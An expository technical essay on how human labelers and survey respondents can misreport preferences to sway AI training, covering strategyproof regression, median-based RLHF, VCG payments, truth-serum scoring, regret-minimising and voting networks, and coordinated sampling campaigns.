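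The usual way to fit such a line is least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors. Fitting a single number this way gives the mean, and a line fitted this way can be manipulated for the same reason as the mean. The further an answer lies from the line, the harder it pulls the line towards it, so respondents gain by exaggerating. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites two signs that people do this. Managers of Zara clothing shops often inflated their stock requests when popular items were scarce, because the company used those requests to forecast demand. In a laboratory study by Perote and others, participants misreported more under least squares than under a strategyproof method.

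Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia proved in 2010 that minimising the sum of absolute errors removes the incentive to misreport when each person supplies one answer and cares about the model's prediction for that case. Every answer has the same influence on the fitted line, however far from it the answer is, so someone whose answer is already above the line can't move it by reporting an even higher number. Several lines can tie for the smallest total error, and Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, extend the proof with a fixed tie-breaking rule that chooses the model with the smallest coefficients overall.

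Until recently, theorists did not know how much accuracy is lost through this protection. For n respondents, the best guarantee for a deterministic strategyproof method was a squared error at most n times the least-squares minimum, which is a weak bound when n is large. Huang and colleagues replace the factor n with d + 1, where d is the number of coefficients in the model. A line has two coefficients, so the squared error of a fitted line is at most three times the minimum, however many people answer.

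Their method gives more weight to cases where the model's prediction can easily change. Each case's weight is the square root of its leverage, a standard measure of this flexibility. Leverage depends only on the public features and adds up to d over all cases. The proof splits the errors into two parts. The first is the same for every possible line, and its squared size is at most the least-squares minimum. The second depends on the line, and the weights limit its squared size to d times that minimum. The total is therefore at most d + 1 times the minimum. If the model predicts the same constant for every case, all the weights are equal and the method reduces to the median, whose ratio of 2 matches d + 1 with d = 1.

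Huang and colleagues also prove that no deterministic strategyproof method has a better worst case. Randomising can lower the bound if people want to minimise their expected absolute error. The developer draws about d/2 respondents at random, fits their answers exactly, and uses least squares for the rest. For a model with 10 coefficients, this reduces the bound from 11 to about 1.83. If people want to minimise their expected squared error, randomising does not improve on 11. A developer rarely knows which kind of error its respondents want to minimise.

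The restriction to one answer per person is serious because annotators usually judge many cases. Suppose Dan judges three cases and wants caution levels of 0, 0 and 1, while Eve judges two and wants 1 for both. The model can learn only one level for all five cases. The median of the five answers is 1, which differs from the levels Dan wants by a total of 2. If Dan instead answers 0 for all three of his cases, the median becomes 0 and the total difference falls to 1.

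People may also care about cases they did not judge. A respondent who reviews one question about medicine might have strong views on how the AI answers everyone else's medical questions. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, calls concerns about what other people receive "nosy preferences" and describes them as ubiquitous in AI systems. The regression results assume that people do not have such preferences.

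### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Annotators in RLHF usually compare responses instead of stating numbers, so the developer has to estimate what each of them values. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an algorithm for this setting, which they call the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. It describes responses by features and labelers by parameters, as in the earlier examples, and has four steps:

1. For each labeler, find the parameters that make that labeler's recorded choices as probable as possible. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE.
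2. Draw a confidence set around each estimate, large enough to contain the parameters behind the labeler's answers with high probability.
3. Choose one set of parameters from each labeler's confidence set and take the median for each feature separately. Doing this for every possible choice gives a set of possible medians.
4. For each policy, meaning each way the AI could respond, calculate welfare under the least favourable of these medians. Train the AI on the policy whose worst case is best.

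For example, suppose caution is the only feature, and three labelers value it at an estimated 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, each give or take 0.3. The median could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Because that whole range is positive, the algorithm makes the AI as cautious as possible. If the margins were 0.6 instead, the median could be anywhere from −0.1 to 1.1. More caution might then reduce welfare, and less caution probably would, so the algorithm leaves the AI neutral on caution.

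The wider margins also show why the method is only approximately strategyproof. The second labeler values caution at 0.5 and gets a neutral AI if she answers sincerely. If she answers as though she valued it at 0.8, the lowest possible median rises from −0.1 to 0.2, and the AI becomes as cautious as possible. She gains because the developer was too uncertain to act on her sincere answers.

Kleine Buening and colleagues put a limit on this gain. With probability at least 1 − δ, labeler i gains no more than

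C · κ_i · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of comparisons each labeler makes, d is the number of features, k is the number of labelers, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. C is a constant that does not depend on these quantities. Quadrupling n halves the bound.

The remaining symbol, κ_i, measures how well labeler i's comparisons cover the ways the AI could behave. With a single feature that the AI can move between −1 and 1, κ_i is 2 if the two responses in each pair differ by 0.5 on that feature. It is 10 if they differ by only 0.1, and the developer then needs 25 times as many comparisons for the same bound. Labelers' answers cannot affect κ_i, which depends only on the pairs they see. The developer can therefore improve the protection by showing every labeler pairs that differ clearly on every feature.

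A second bound covers lost welfare, meaning how far the average labeler's utility falls below what the best policy would give:

C · √(d · log(k/δ) / k) + C · k · κ* · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

The first term comes from using a median instead of a mean, and it shrinks as more labelers take part. The second comes from errors in estimating each labeler's parameters. In the second term, κ* measures coverage of only the best policy, for the labeler whose comparisons cover it worst. The bound holds whether labelers answer sincerely or follow any strategy that is best for them regardless of what the others do.

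Because of the factor k in the second term, the guarantee requires a very large number of comparisons from each labeler. With 10 features, 100 labelers, a 5% chance of failure, and C and κ* set to 1 for illustration, each labeler would have to make about 18 million comparisons to reduce the second term to 0.1. In OpenAI's exercise, participants ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts, which is equivalent to 30 to 120 paired comparisons. The algorithm may do much better in practice than this worst case, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for so few comparisons.

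### Assumptions behind the algorithm

The guarantees assume that each labeler's utility is a sum of known features, each multiplied by a fixed parameter. They also assume that the developer can choose a policy that gives any combination of average feature values within fixed limits for each feature. This second assumption lets the method avoid the 1/k bound on strategyproof methods.

The box turns training into a series of majority votes, one for each feature. The best policy pushes a feature to its upper limit if the median parameter for that feature is positive, and to its lower limit if the median is negative. A labeler whose parameter has the same sign as the median already gets what she wants on that feature. If her sign differs, exaggerating her view doesn't change the median's sign. The method is therefore fully strategyproof when it uses exact parameters instead of estimates.

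Real responses do not cover every combination of feature values, since an answer cannot be both as short and as detailed as possible. In the earlier example, response a has features (1/2, 1/2) for detail and caution, and response b has (3/4, 0). Three labelers have parameters (1, 0.4), (0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0). The medians are 0.5 and 0.4, so a scores 0.45, b scores 0.375, and the method picks a. If the first labeler claims not to care about caution, the median for caution falls to 0 and the method picks b. Her true utility rises from 0.7 to 0.75, even though the developer knows everyone's stated parameters exactly.

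The welfare bound is also weak because its proof relies on the median of the labelers' parameters approaching their average as more labelers join. This happens when views lie symmetrically around the average, but may not when they are lopsided. Suppose 60% of labelers value a feature at 0.1 and 40% value it at −1. The median is 0.1 and the average is −0.34, however many people take part. The method pushes the feature up, and labelers lose 0.34 on average instead of gaining 0.34, because the median doesn't reflect how much more strongly the 40% care.

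The guarantee also covers only some lies. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that a labeler picks a false set of parameters and answers every comparison as someone with those parameters would. They leave out labelers who reverse their sincere answers in selected cases.

Wojtowicz and colleagues study a rule that does not need a box of features. The AI follows the result of a separate vote on each query it will face. They prove that this is strategyproof if a person's total benefit is the sum of her benefits from each query. Like the median, the rule does not account for how strongly people feel. It also requires the developer to know or predict how each person would vote on every query.

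### Charging people for their influence

Payments can take strength of feeling into account without rewarding exaggeration. The standard method is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists. It chooses the option with the highest total reported value and charges each participant for the loss that her participation causes the others:

payment = (best total the others could get without her) − (total the others get with her)

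The two-labeler example from the previous section shows the effect. Response a gives both labelers a utility of 1/2, and response b gives 3/4 to labeler 1 and nothing to labeler 2. If both are sincere, the developer picks a. Labeler 1 pays nothing, because labeler 2 would also have received a without her, and she keeps 1/2. If she pretends to dislike caution, the developer picks b. Labeler 2 then loses 1/2, so labeler 1 pays 1/2 and keeps 1/4, which is less than she gets by being sincere.

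Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapt this to language models in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*. They imagine several groups, such as a company's departments or a city's hospitals, that share the cost of one language model. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The provider then trains the shared model to maximise the sum of the groups' values, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

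Without payments, a group can almost always gain by misreporting its preferences. Sun and colleagues prove that if a group sees some value in every response but does not value them all equally, it can gain by underrating the response it likes least, whatever the other groups report. The basic VCG mechanism does not account for the training penalty, so they use a generalised version that does. Under this version, each group does best by reporting its true size and preferences, and a truthful group never pays more than the model is worth to it.

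The guarantee holds approximately when the estimated rewards have small errors. If each estimated reward is within ε of the reported one, a group of w members can gain at most 2wε by lying. For a group of 5 and an error of 0.01, that is 0.1. If each member values a perfect response at 1, the most the group could get from a model is 5, so lying gains them at most 2% of that.

Sun and colleagues show that, for common training penalties, any payment rule that makes sincerity the best policy must set the same charges as theirs, apart from an amount that depends only on the other groups' reports. A developer can still pay every participant a flat fee and subtract the charge, so that most people end up with money, but the fees may cost the developer more than the charges bring in.

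Calculating the charges takes a lot of compute because the developer has to find out what model it would have trained without each group, which means n additional training runs for n groups. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The developer can reuse checkpoints saved during the main run, which requires no extra training but no longer strictly guarantees sincerity. It can also stop the additional runs early, which preserves the guarantee but can produce negative charges, meaning the developer pays the group.

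Sun and colleagues tested the mechanism with Llama-2 7B, an open language model. In the first test, one group wanted a harmless assistant and the other wanted a funny one. In the second, one group wanted faithful summaries of Reddit posts and the other wanted high-quality ones. The groups had 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3 members. The researchers trained a model for each goal, blended the two in different proportions, and picked the blend with the highest total value. They then let one group overstate its size or exaggerate how much its preferences differed from the other group's. Both lies got the group a model it liked better. Once the group had to pay, it got the highest net benefit by reporting sincerely in every setting.

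The groups in these experiments were reward models with invented sizes, so the results confirm that the formula works on a real language model but do not show how people would respond to it. The method also requires an objective that adds up the groups' values. Sun and colleagues note that this excludes Nash welfare and rules that protect the worst-off group, which are the cases p = 0 and p → −∞ in the family of learned criteria from the first section. A developer who has learned from the public that equality matters may therefore be unable to use these charges to keep answers sincere.

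### Labelers who report probabilities

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to labelers who state how strongly they favour each answer. Suppose one labeler gives the first of two answers 0.6 and the second 0.4, while all the others give them 0.2 and 0.8. The developer takes the lowest figure anyone gave each answer, here 0.2 and 0.4, and rescales these to sum to 1, which gives 1/3 and 2/3.

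The lone labeler can do better by reporting 13/15 and 2/15. The lowest figures are then 0.2 and 2/15, which rescale to 0.6 and 0.4, her true opinion. Because the rule uses only the lowest figure for each answer, one labeler could dictate the result this way no matter how many others there are.

Park and colleagues respond by proposing to charge each labeler an amount that reflects how much worse off her report makes the others. They model a labeler's loss as the distance between her true opinion and the combined one, plus this charge, and set out to show that a suitable charge makes sincerity her best choice whatever the others report. They acknowledge that most existing RLHF systems don't charge labelers, but argue that a government agency could tax them if it regulated a single shared model, or that a company could vary what it pays each of them.

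### Objections to charging people over values

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they consider them impractical in many real applications. For hospitals that buy a shared model, a charge is part of the price. But members of the public who answer a survey about AI usually expect to receive money, and some would refuse to take part if they might owe it, leaving a sample that is no longer representative. The developer could solve this by paying each participant a flat fee large enough to cover any charge.

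A deeper problem is that these mechanisms measure how much people care by how much they would pay, which works only if a dollar is worth the same to everyone. A wealthy respondent can offer more than a poor one who feels just as strongly, and so gets more influence. Many people also object to making an AI's treatment of, say, religious minorities depend on what anyone would pay for it. Supporters of payments can reply that the median, which doesn't use money, lets an indifferent majority overrule a minority that cares deeply. But a developer could address that problem without payments by using Moulin's fixed numbers, at least on a single scale.

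Labelers can be rewarded for sincere answers with influence instead of money. In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Hao and Duan (2024) consider labelers who give feedback repeatedly, and they adjust each labeler's weight over time to encourage truthful answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe the method as identifying the most accurate labeler. This makes sense if labelers are estimating something with a correct answer. On a question of values, a labeler who disagrees with the rest may be sincere, and a developer who reduced her weight for disagreeing would be penalising dissent. The model also assumes that labelers want to influence the estimated preferences rather than the behaviour of the final AI.

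### Scoring answers that nobody can check

Economists have also designed payments for answers that can't be checked. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) names two as relevant to RLHF: peer prediction, which Miller and others proposed in 2005, and the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004. Both score a respondent by comparing her answer with other people's.

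Simply paying people for agreeing with others would encourage everyone to give the popular answer. The truth serum instead rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Each respondent gives her own answer and also estimates what share of the others will give each answer. Her answer then earns

information score = ln(actual share giving this answer / average predicted share)

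where the average is a geometric mean. A second score rewards her for predicting the shares accurately.

This favours sincerity because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose a developer asks whether an AI should refuse to write political advertisements, and everyone initially thinks it equally likely that 60% or 20% of the public would say yes. Someone who would say yes herself raises the probability of the 60% figure to 75%, so she expects 50% of people to say yes. Someone who would say no lowers that probability to one in three, and expects 33% to say yes.

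If everyone is sincere and the true share is 60%, the average predicted share for yes is about 0.43. A yes then scores ln(0.6/0.43), or about 0.34, and a no scores −0.34. If the true share is 20%, a yes scores −0.59 and a no scores 0.24. Each respondent weighs these outcomes by how likely she thinks they are:

| True opinion | Expected score for answering yes | Expected score for answering no |
|---|---|---|
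| Yes | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| No | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Both kinds of respondent expect to do better by telling the truth, and the "no" respondents don't need to know whether they are in the majority. Prelec proved that this holds generally in large samples if people share the same starting beliefs and everyone else answers sincerely.

Peer prediction needs no second question, but the developer has to know those starting beliefs. The method turns each person's answer into a forecast of what another respondent will say. In this example, a yes becomes a forecast of a 50% chance that the other person says yes, and a no becomes a forecast of 33%. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other person's actual answer. A person who thinks yes expects a higher score if she answers sincerely (−0.69) than if she lies (−0.75).

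This version's weakness is that respondents can score higher by ignoring the question. If everybody answers no, each forecast gives a 67% chance to the other person's answer, and everyone scores −0.41. That is more than either kind of respondent expects from answering sincerely, and nobody gains by being the only one to switch to yes. Under the truth serum, a unanimous answer that everyone predicted earns an information score of zero, which is less than sincere respondents expect.

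Scoring rules can reward laziness in other ways. Stanford's chapter describes work by Hartline and colleagues on students who graded each other's assignments. Under one scoring rule, a student who gave every assignment 80% could earn an accuracy score of 96% without reading any of them. The researchers redesigned the rule to widen the gap between the rewards for careful and careless grading.

These methods reward answers that carry information about what people think, and they assume that respondents care only about their score. A person who also cares what the AI does will weigh that against her score. If the developer pays $10 per point, someone who thinks yes loses about $3 on average by answering no. Suppose the AI's refusal rate will equal the share of yes answers, and moving it from 100% to 0% would be worth $1,000 to her. She might approve of refusals in principle but work for a campaign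 that needs the advertisements. In a sample of 1,000, her false answer lowers the rate by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $1 to her. This is less than the $3 she would lose, so the payment is enough to keep her sincere.

In a panel of ten, the same lie moves the rate by 10 percentage points and is worth $100. The developer would have to pay about $330 per point to outweigh that, and offer this to all ten people, because it cannot tell which of them care so much. The truth serum is also less reliable in a group that small, since Prelec's proof assumes that each person has a negligible effect on the averages.

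## Testing an aggregation rule that was itself learned from data

The median and the payment schemes have simple formulas, so theorists can prove how much a respondent could gain by misreporting. A developer may instead learn the rule from data, by fitting a criterion to people's judgments or by training a neural network to pick winners. Learned rules usually have no such proof, so the developer has to test them.

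### Two openings for manipulation

A respondent can misreport to change how a learned rule decides the current case once the developer has fixed it, or to change how it will decide later cases while the developer is still fitting it.

The power means from the first section can show how a group might manipulate a fixed rule. Suppose a developer has chosen p = 0.5, which scores an outcome for two groups as ((√u_1 + √u_2)/2)². Outcome C gives each group a benefit of 6, and outcome D gives the first group 16 and the second group 1. C scores 6 and D scores 6.25, so the AI picks D. If the developer learns these benefits by asking the groups, the second group can claim that D is worth only 0.8 to it. D's score then falls to 5.99, the AI picks C, and the second group's true benefit rises from 1 to 6.

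*Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) models manipulation that happens before a rule has been learned. A user privately holds a dataset and sends the learner a report about it. The user can send any report without penalty, and the learner cannot verify it. The learner then chooses a model. The user wants a model that suits her own interests, whereas an attacker who poisons data inserts or alters it to make the model worse.

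*Strategyproof Learning* (2021) describes a user who biases the global model that all users share. She constructs a false model and labels her data as that model would, so her labels don't contradict one another.

An and Du cite a related 2019 result by Nedelec and others, which showed that bidders in repeated auctions can exploit a seller who adjusts the auction in response to past bids, even without fully knowing how the seller adjusts it. An and Du list protection against this as an open problem.

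### How one false answer can change a later decision

Suppose a developer asks 100 people to compare outcome A, which gives two groups 4 each, with outcome B, which gives them 9 and 1. The developer uses their answers to estimate p, then uses p to choose between C and D.

A scores 4 at every p because both groups get the same. B also scores 4 at p = 0.5, but less below that value and more above it. C and D tie at about p = 0.448, and D wins above that because a higher p favours unequal outcomes. As p approaches infinity, only the best-off group counts, which *Optimal Voting* (2026) describes as largely representing unfairness.

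The developer fits p with the variant of the Bradley–Terry formula that Pardeshi and colleagues use. With the factor for how sharply people discriminate set to 10 for illustration, it is

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 · (ln M(B) − ln M(A))))

where M is the power mean. With only one pair to compare, the best-fitting p makes this probability equal to the share of people who chose B.

One respondent, Fay, has a p of 0.47. By her standard B scores 3.94 and D scores 6.11, so she sincerely prefers A to B and D to C. Of the other 99 people, 43 choose B and 56 choose A.

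If Fay answers A, the share for B is 43%. The fitted gap in log welfare is ln(43/57)/10, or −0.028, so B's score is 4 · exp(−0.028) = 3.89 and p = 0.447. If she answers B, the share is 44%, the gap is −0.024, and p rises to 0.454.

| Fay's answer | Fitted p | Scores of A and B | Scores of C and D | AI's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (sincere) | 0.447 | 4 and 3.89 | 6 and 5.99 | A, C |
| B (misreport) | 0.454 | 4 and 3.90 | 6 and 6.03 | A, D |

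The misreport does Fay no harm on the question she was asked, because the AI still ranks A above B. It also gets her D instead of C, a gain of 0.11 by her own standard.

The example is deliberately a close call. If only 30 of the others had chosen B, Fay's answer could not have changed either decision. To calculate her gain, she would also need to know that a choice between C and D was coming. But a rough guess may be enough to tempt her, as it was with the mean. If she expects the fitted p to fall below her own, she has a reason to push it up.

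Fay could also shift the result further than she wants if others misreport too. Suppose eight of the 100 people share Fay's view, and 43 of the rest choose B. If all eight misreport, B gets 51% and the fitted p passes 0.5. The AI then prefers B to A, which all eight think is wrong.

A test that starts with the finished rule would miss all of this, because p is already fixed by then. A tester has to alter some answers, refit the rule and see how the later decisions change.

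### Training a network to keep regret low

For a respondent i, let v_i be her true view, v_−i the other people's answers, f the rule, and u_i the value she places on a result. Her regret is

regret_i = max over v′ of u_i(f(v′, v_−i)) − u_i(f(v_i, v_−i))

Here v′ is any answer she could give. Regret cannot be negative, since she can always answer sincerely. f has to include both the fitting and the decisions that follow in order to cover manipulation of the fitting stage. With f defined this way, Fay's regret is 0.11.

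Most research on how to learn rules with low regret concerns auctions. RegretNet, which Dütting and others introduced in 2019, is a neural network that takes everyone's bids and returns who gets which items and what they pay. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) explains that RegretNet's training alternates between searching for profitable lies and changing the network to make them less profitable.

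The inner search starts from a simulated bidder's truthful bid and, with the network held fixed, repeatedly changes the bid a little in the direction that most increases her benefit. After a set number of steps (25 in Curry and colleagues' training runs), her gain over truthful bidding is the estimate of her regret.

The outer update then changes the network to minimise

−revenue + Σ λ_i · regret_i + (ρ/2) · (Σ regret_i)²

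The numbers λ_i and ρ set the penalty for regret. Every few batches of data, the program raises each λ_i by ρ times the regret that remains, so the penalty keeps growing until regret is close to zero. A developer who aggregates public judgments could use the same method to maximize welfare instead of revenue.

### Why a weak search understates regret

The inner search returns the best lie it has found, but a better one may exist, so the estimated gain from lying can be too low. It cannot be too high as long as the program calculates each gain correctly.

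One cause of underestimated regret is stopping the search too soon. In the five-person example, the person whose true view is 0.6 can move the mean 0.08 closer to that view by reporting 1. A search that starts at 0.6 and stops at 0.7 finds a gain of only 0.02, a quarter of her regret.

The search can also underestimate regret depending on where it starts. In the previous section, someone who most wanted a full answer (1) and least wanted a half-answer (0.5) got a median of 0.5 by being sincere. Reporting slightly less than 1 doesn't change the median, so a search that starts at her sincere answer finds no improvement nearby and estimates her regret as zero. She could gain by reporting 0, but the search would find this only if it also started from an answer below 0.5.

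*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for several learned auctions. It repeated each network's original test and then searched more carefully. The table gives the average regret it found with three bidders and ten items, each worth 0.5 to a bidder on average.

| Learned auction | Regret in the original test | Regret in the more careful search |
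|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| ALGnet | 0.0016 | 0.0047 |
| RegretFormer | 0.0052 | 0.3658 |

RegretFormer's true regret was at least 70 times the original estimate. The original test had used a single starting point for each bidder, while RegretNet's used 1,000. RegretFormer also earned the most revenue of the three, which You and colleagues suggest it achieved by giving up strategyproofness.

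A search can use more computation and still find less regret. A search with RegretNet's settings (1,000 starting points and 2,000 steps) found a regret of 0.011 in RegretFormer. A search with ALGnet's settings used only 300 starting points and 300 steps but found a regret of 0.144, because it changed the bids by much smaller amounts at each step.

The method proposed by You et al. first finds the best lie about each item separately, keeping the bids on all other items truthful. It then uses these lies, singly and together, as starting points for a search over all the items. For ALGnet with five bidders and ten items, the method took 1.2 hours and found as much regret as a brute-force search that took 217 hours.

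A bidder's regret is at least what she gains from her best lie about a single item, so that gain can also be used to check other searches. For ALGnet with three bidders, it averaged 0.0022, more than the regret of 0.0016 found in the original test. The original search had therefore missed lies that involved only one item.

A weak search does more harm during training than in a final test. The outer update can penalise only the lies that the inner search finds, so training may leave other lies as profitable as before. If the developer then tests the rule with the same search, the test will miss those lies too.

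### Voting networks trained against strategic voters

*Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (Li, Shah and Giusti, 2026) applies this kind of training to voting without payments. Its voting network represents an election as a graph that links every voter to every candidate, and labels each link with the voter's score for that candidate. The network returns each candidate's probability of winning. By design, the names of the voters and candidates do not affect these probabilities.

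Li and colleagues first checked that the network could imitate familiar voting methods. They trained it on elections with 3 to 50 voters and 2 to 10 candidates, then tested it on elections with 100 voters and 20 candidates. The network picked the same winner as the Borda count every time, as plurality voting 92% of the time, and as instant runoff 49% of the time.

They then trained the voting network to maximise welfare, measured in separate runs as the sum of the voters' utilities, their product, or the utility of the worst-off voter. A second network, the strategy network, turned voters' true utilities into strategic votes. On average 20% of voters used it, and the rest voted sincerely. The strategy network learned to raise each strategic voter's expected utility while the voting network stayed fixed. The voting network learned to keep welfare high despite the strategic votes.

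The strategic voters had one of three levels of information. In the private setting, each voter knew only her own utilities. In the public setting, each knew everyone's utilities. In the results setting, each knew who would win if everybody voted sincerely.

To see whether the protection lasted, Li and colleagues froze the adversarially trained voting network and trained a new strategy network against it. They compared it with a voting network that had learned only from sincere votes. In the private setting, the adversarially trained network kept welfare higher in every combination of dataset and welfare measure. In the public setting, it was resilient in 6 of the 9 combinations, and in some of the others it did worse than the network without adversarial training. In the results setting, it was not robust.

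The strategy network probably missed some lies that would have helped the voter, so the 6 successes may overstate how safe the rule is. A voter who knows everyone's utilities and the voting rule could in principle work out who would win a sincere election. The public setting should therefore be at least as easy to exploit as the results setting, yet the network did less damage there.

Welfare did stay high in the results setting when the voting network could keep adapting to the strategic voters. Li and colleagues compare this to adjusting an election's rules after each vote. In a real process, continued adjustment would again let voters manipulate the fitting, because they could misreport in one election to influence the rule used in the next. Li and colleagues studied only single elections.

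Their tests also leave out voters who coordinate and do not fully explore other proportions of strategic voters. They measured welfare and the strategic voters' utility, but not the most that any one voter could gain. Even the "sincere" votes may include exaggerated ones. One dataset came from a 2017 survey in which voters in Grenoble rated French presidential candidates by marking a line. Li and colleagues suspect that some voters exaggerated, because many of the marks were at the extremes.

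### Copying a rule's results without its principles

Training a network to imitate a rule with known properties is not enough to avoid these problems, even if the network imitates the rule well. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (Hornischer and Terzopoulou, 2025) shows why. Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained three types of neural network to copy plurality voting, the Borda count and Copeland's method, which elects the candidate who wins the most head-to-head contests. They then checked whether the networks satisfied the axioms, the formal principles voting theorists use to judge these methods.

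Under all three methods, the result doesn't depend on which voter cast which ballot (anonymity) or on what the candidates are called (neutrality). One network copied plurality voting with 95.4% accuracy but satisfied neutrality in only 80.5% of elections.

Hornischer and Terzopoulou used a strict test of neutrality, renaming the candidates in 50 different ways for each election and counting a violation if any renaming changed the result. If failures were independent, an error rate of about 0.4% per renaming would produce violations in 19.5% of elections. But a campaign needs only one favourable case. If the order in which a developer lists four chatbot responses can change the winner, someone who controls the order may be able to choose the result without misreporting any preferences.

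Building the symmetry into the network helped more reliably than adding training examples with renamed candidates or reordered voters. Five candidates can be assigned names in 120 ways, and averaging the network's output over all of them guarantees neutrality. In one network trained directly on the axioms, this raised neutrality from 72.5% to 100%. The same approach is impractical for voters, because 55 people can be put in about 10^73 orders. Another network therefore averaged its outputs over a random sample of 120 reorderings, and satisfied anonymity only 89.8% of the time.

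Hornischer and Terzopoulou did not test the axiom of strategyproofness, but similar reasoning applies to it. Suppose a network gives the same result as the median for 95% of sampled sets of answers. The theorem that protects the median from manipulation does not cover the other 5%, and a respondent may be able to switch between the two kinds of case by misreporting.

### Where certification has succeeded

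Instead of searching for lies, a certificate proves that no one can gain more than a stated amount by lying. Curry and colleagues produced such certificates for small learned auctions. They rebuilt RegretNet so that an integer program, an exact optimisation method, could represent every part of it. The program finds the best possible lie for one bidder, given that bidder's true values and everyone else's bids.

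In auctions with one or two bidders and two items, where a bidder's benefit could be at most 2, the certified regret averaged between 0.004 and 0.019. An ordinary search found only about 60–80% of that regret on average. In a few cases, the regret was around 0.1.

Each certificate covers only one set of true values and competing bids. Curry and colleagues tested auctions with up to three bidders and three items. With two bidders and three items, computing each certificate took 161 seconds on average. They checked random samples, so regret could be higher in other cases.

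In *GemNet*, Wang, Jiang and Parkes (2024) go further and prove exact strategyproofness for every possible set of values. Their network offers each bidder a menu of priced bundles that depends only on the other bidders' bids. She gets whichever option is best for her according to her own bid, so she has no reason to lie. However, two bidders may choose the same item.

To prevent this, Wang and colleagues adjust the prices after training so that conflicting options are never the most attractive. They do this at each point on a grid of possible values, adding a safety margin large enough to cover any change in the menus between neighboring points, so the guarantee also holds between them. They tested the method with up to 8 bidders and 10 items, and its revenue was slightly below that of RegretNet, which is only approximately strategyproof.

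Both results rely on payments. Without them, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out an exact certificate for most voting rules, unless the developer can restrict people's preferences. Li and colleagues leave worst-case guarantees for learned voting rules to future research.

If answers lie on a single scale and preferences are single-peaked, a developer could avoid needing a certificate by learning only the fixed numbers in Moulin's version of the median. The rule is strategyproof whatever those numbers are, as long as the people now answering cannot influence them. If the numbers came from an earlier survey, people who took part in both could still have misreported in the first.

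### A test procedure

For most learned rules, then, a developer has to search for lies that benefit the respondent. It can simulate respondents whose true views it has chosen and calculate exactly what each one gains by misreporting. If respondents' answers also help to fit the rule, each trial has to refit it. Refitting one number such as p is quick, but retraining a large reward model for each possible lie would take a great deal of computation, so a developer may have to use a smaller model for most trials.

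The search should be stronger than the one used in training, with more starting points, more steps and several step sizes. It should also try lies that people are likely to think of, such as moving a slider to the end or ranking a strong rival last. Reversing one answer at a time gives a minimum for how much a respondent could gain by lying, and the same kind of minimum exposed the faulty test of ALGnet. A respondent who makes 30 comparisons has over a billion possible sets of answers, but there are only 30 single reversals to test. If the full search finds a smaller gain than the best single reversal, the search has failed.

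An outside auditor may be able to submit answers and see results but not inspect the rule. Feng, Schrijvers and Sodomka (2019) developed algorithms for this situation in advertising auctions in *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions*. The algorithms estimate regret through repeated trials and measure how certain the estimate is. One version searches for the highest regret across all values a bidder might have.

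Testing individuals one at a time can miss lies that work only for a group. Suppose two of the 100 people in the earlier example share Fay's view, and 42 of the other 98 choose B. If one of the two misreports, B gets 43%, p is 0.447 and the AI still picks C. Neither can gain alone, so both have a regret of zero. If both misreport, B gets 44% and the AI picks D, which they both prefer. A tester should therefore let groups of different sizes choose their answers together and record whether every member gains.

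The developer should also vary the population. If every simulated population resembles one in which 30% of people choose B, the tests will show that no single respondent can sway the choice between C and D, and the developer will miss what Fay can do when the share is 43%. The number of respondents, the options, the spread of opinion and the proportion who answer strategically can all differ from those in the training data. So can people's knowledge of one another's views, which made a large difference in Li and colleagues' experiments.

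Finally, the developer should report the largest regret it found as well as the average. If Fay could gain 0.11 in 10 out of 1,000 simulated populations and nothing in the rest, her average regret would be only about 0.001. The largest regret found tends to rise as the developer tries more cases, so the developer should also state how many it tried and how it searched.

The test should also describe who could gain from manipulation. Curry and colleagues recall that some Boston parents gamed the city's school assignment system by misreporting their preferences, while others did not. The city replaced it with a strategyproof system for reasons of fairness.

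## Organised campaigns to sway the sample

A group can also change a result by changing who answers. The tests in the previous section take a fixed set of respondents and search for lies that would benefit them, so they would miss a group that recruits its own supporters or one person who invents hundreds of respondents. The effect of such a campaign depends on its share of the sample, the aggregation rule, and how divided the public is.

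### How far a coordinated share moves each rule

Suppose people's sincere views on how much weight an AI should give to equality are spread evenly from 0 to 0.8, so the mean and the median are both 0.40. A campaign then supplies 10% of the sample, and all its members answer 1. The mean rises to 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46. The median rises less, to about 0.44, because half of the whole sample is 0.5/0.9, or 55.6%, of the sincere respondents, and that share of them hold views below 0.44.

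The campaigners would have got the same median by answering 0.5, since only the number of answers above the middle matters. With the mean, answers of 0.5 would have moved the result only to 0.41.

The median does much worse when opinion is divided. Suppose 52% of people want a weight of 0.2 and 48% want 0.8. The mean is 0.488 and the median is 0.2. If a campaign supplies 5% of the sample and answers 1, the mean rises to about 0.514. The people at 0.2 now make up only 0.95 × 52% = 49.4% of the sample, so the median jumps to 0.8. A campaign of just under 4% would have been enough.

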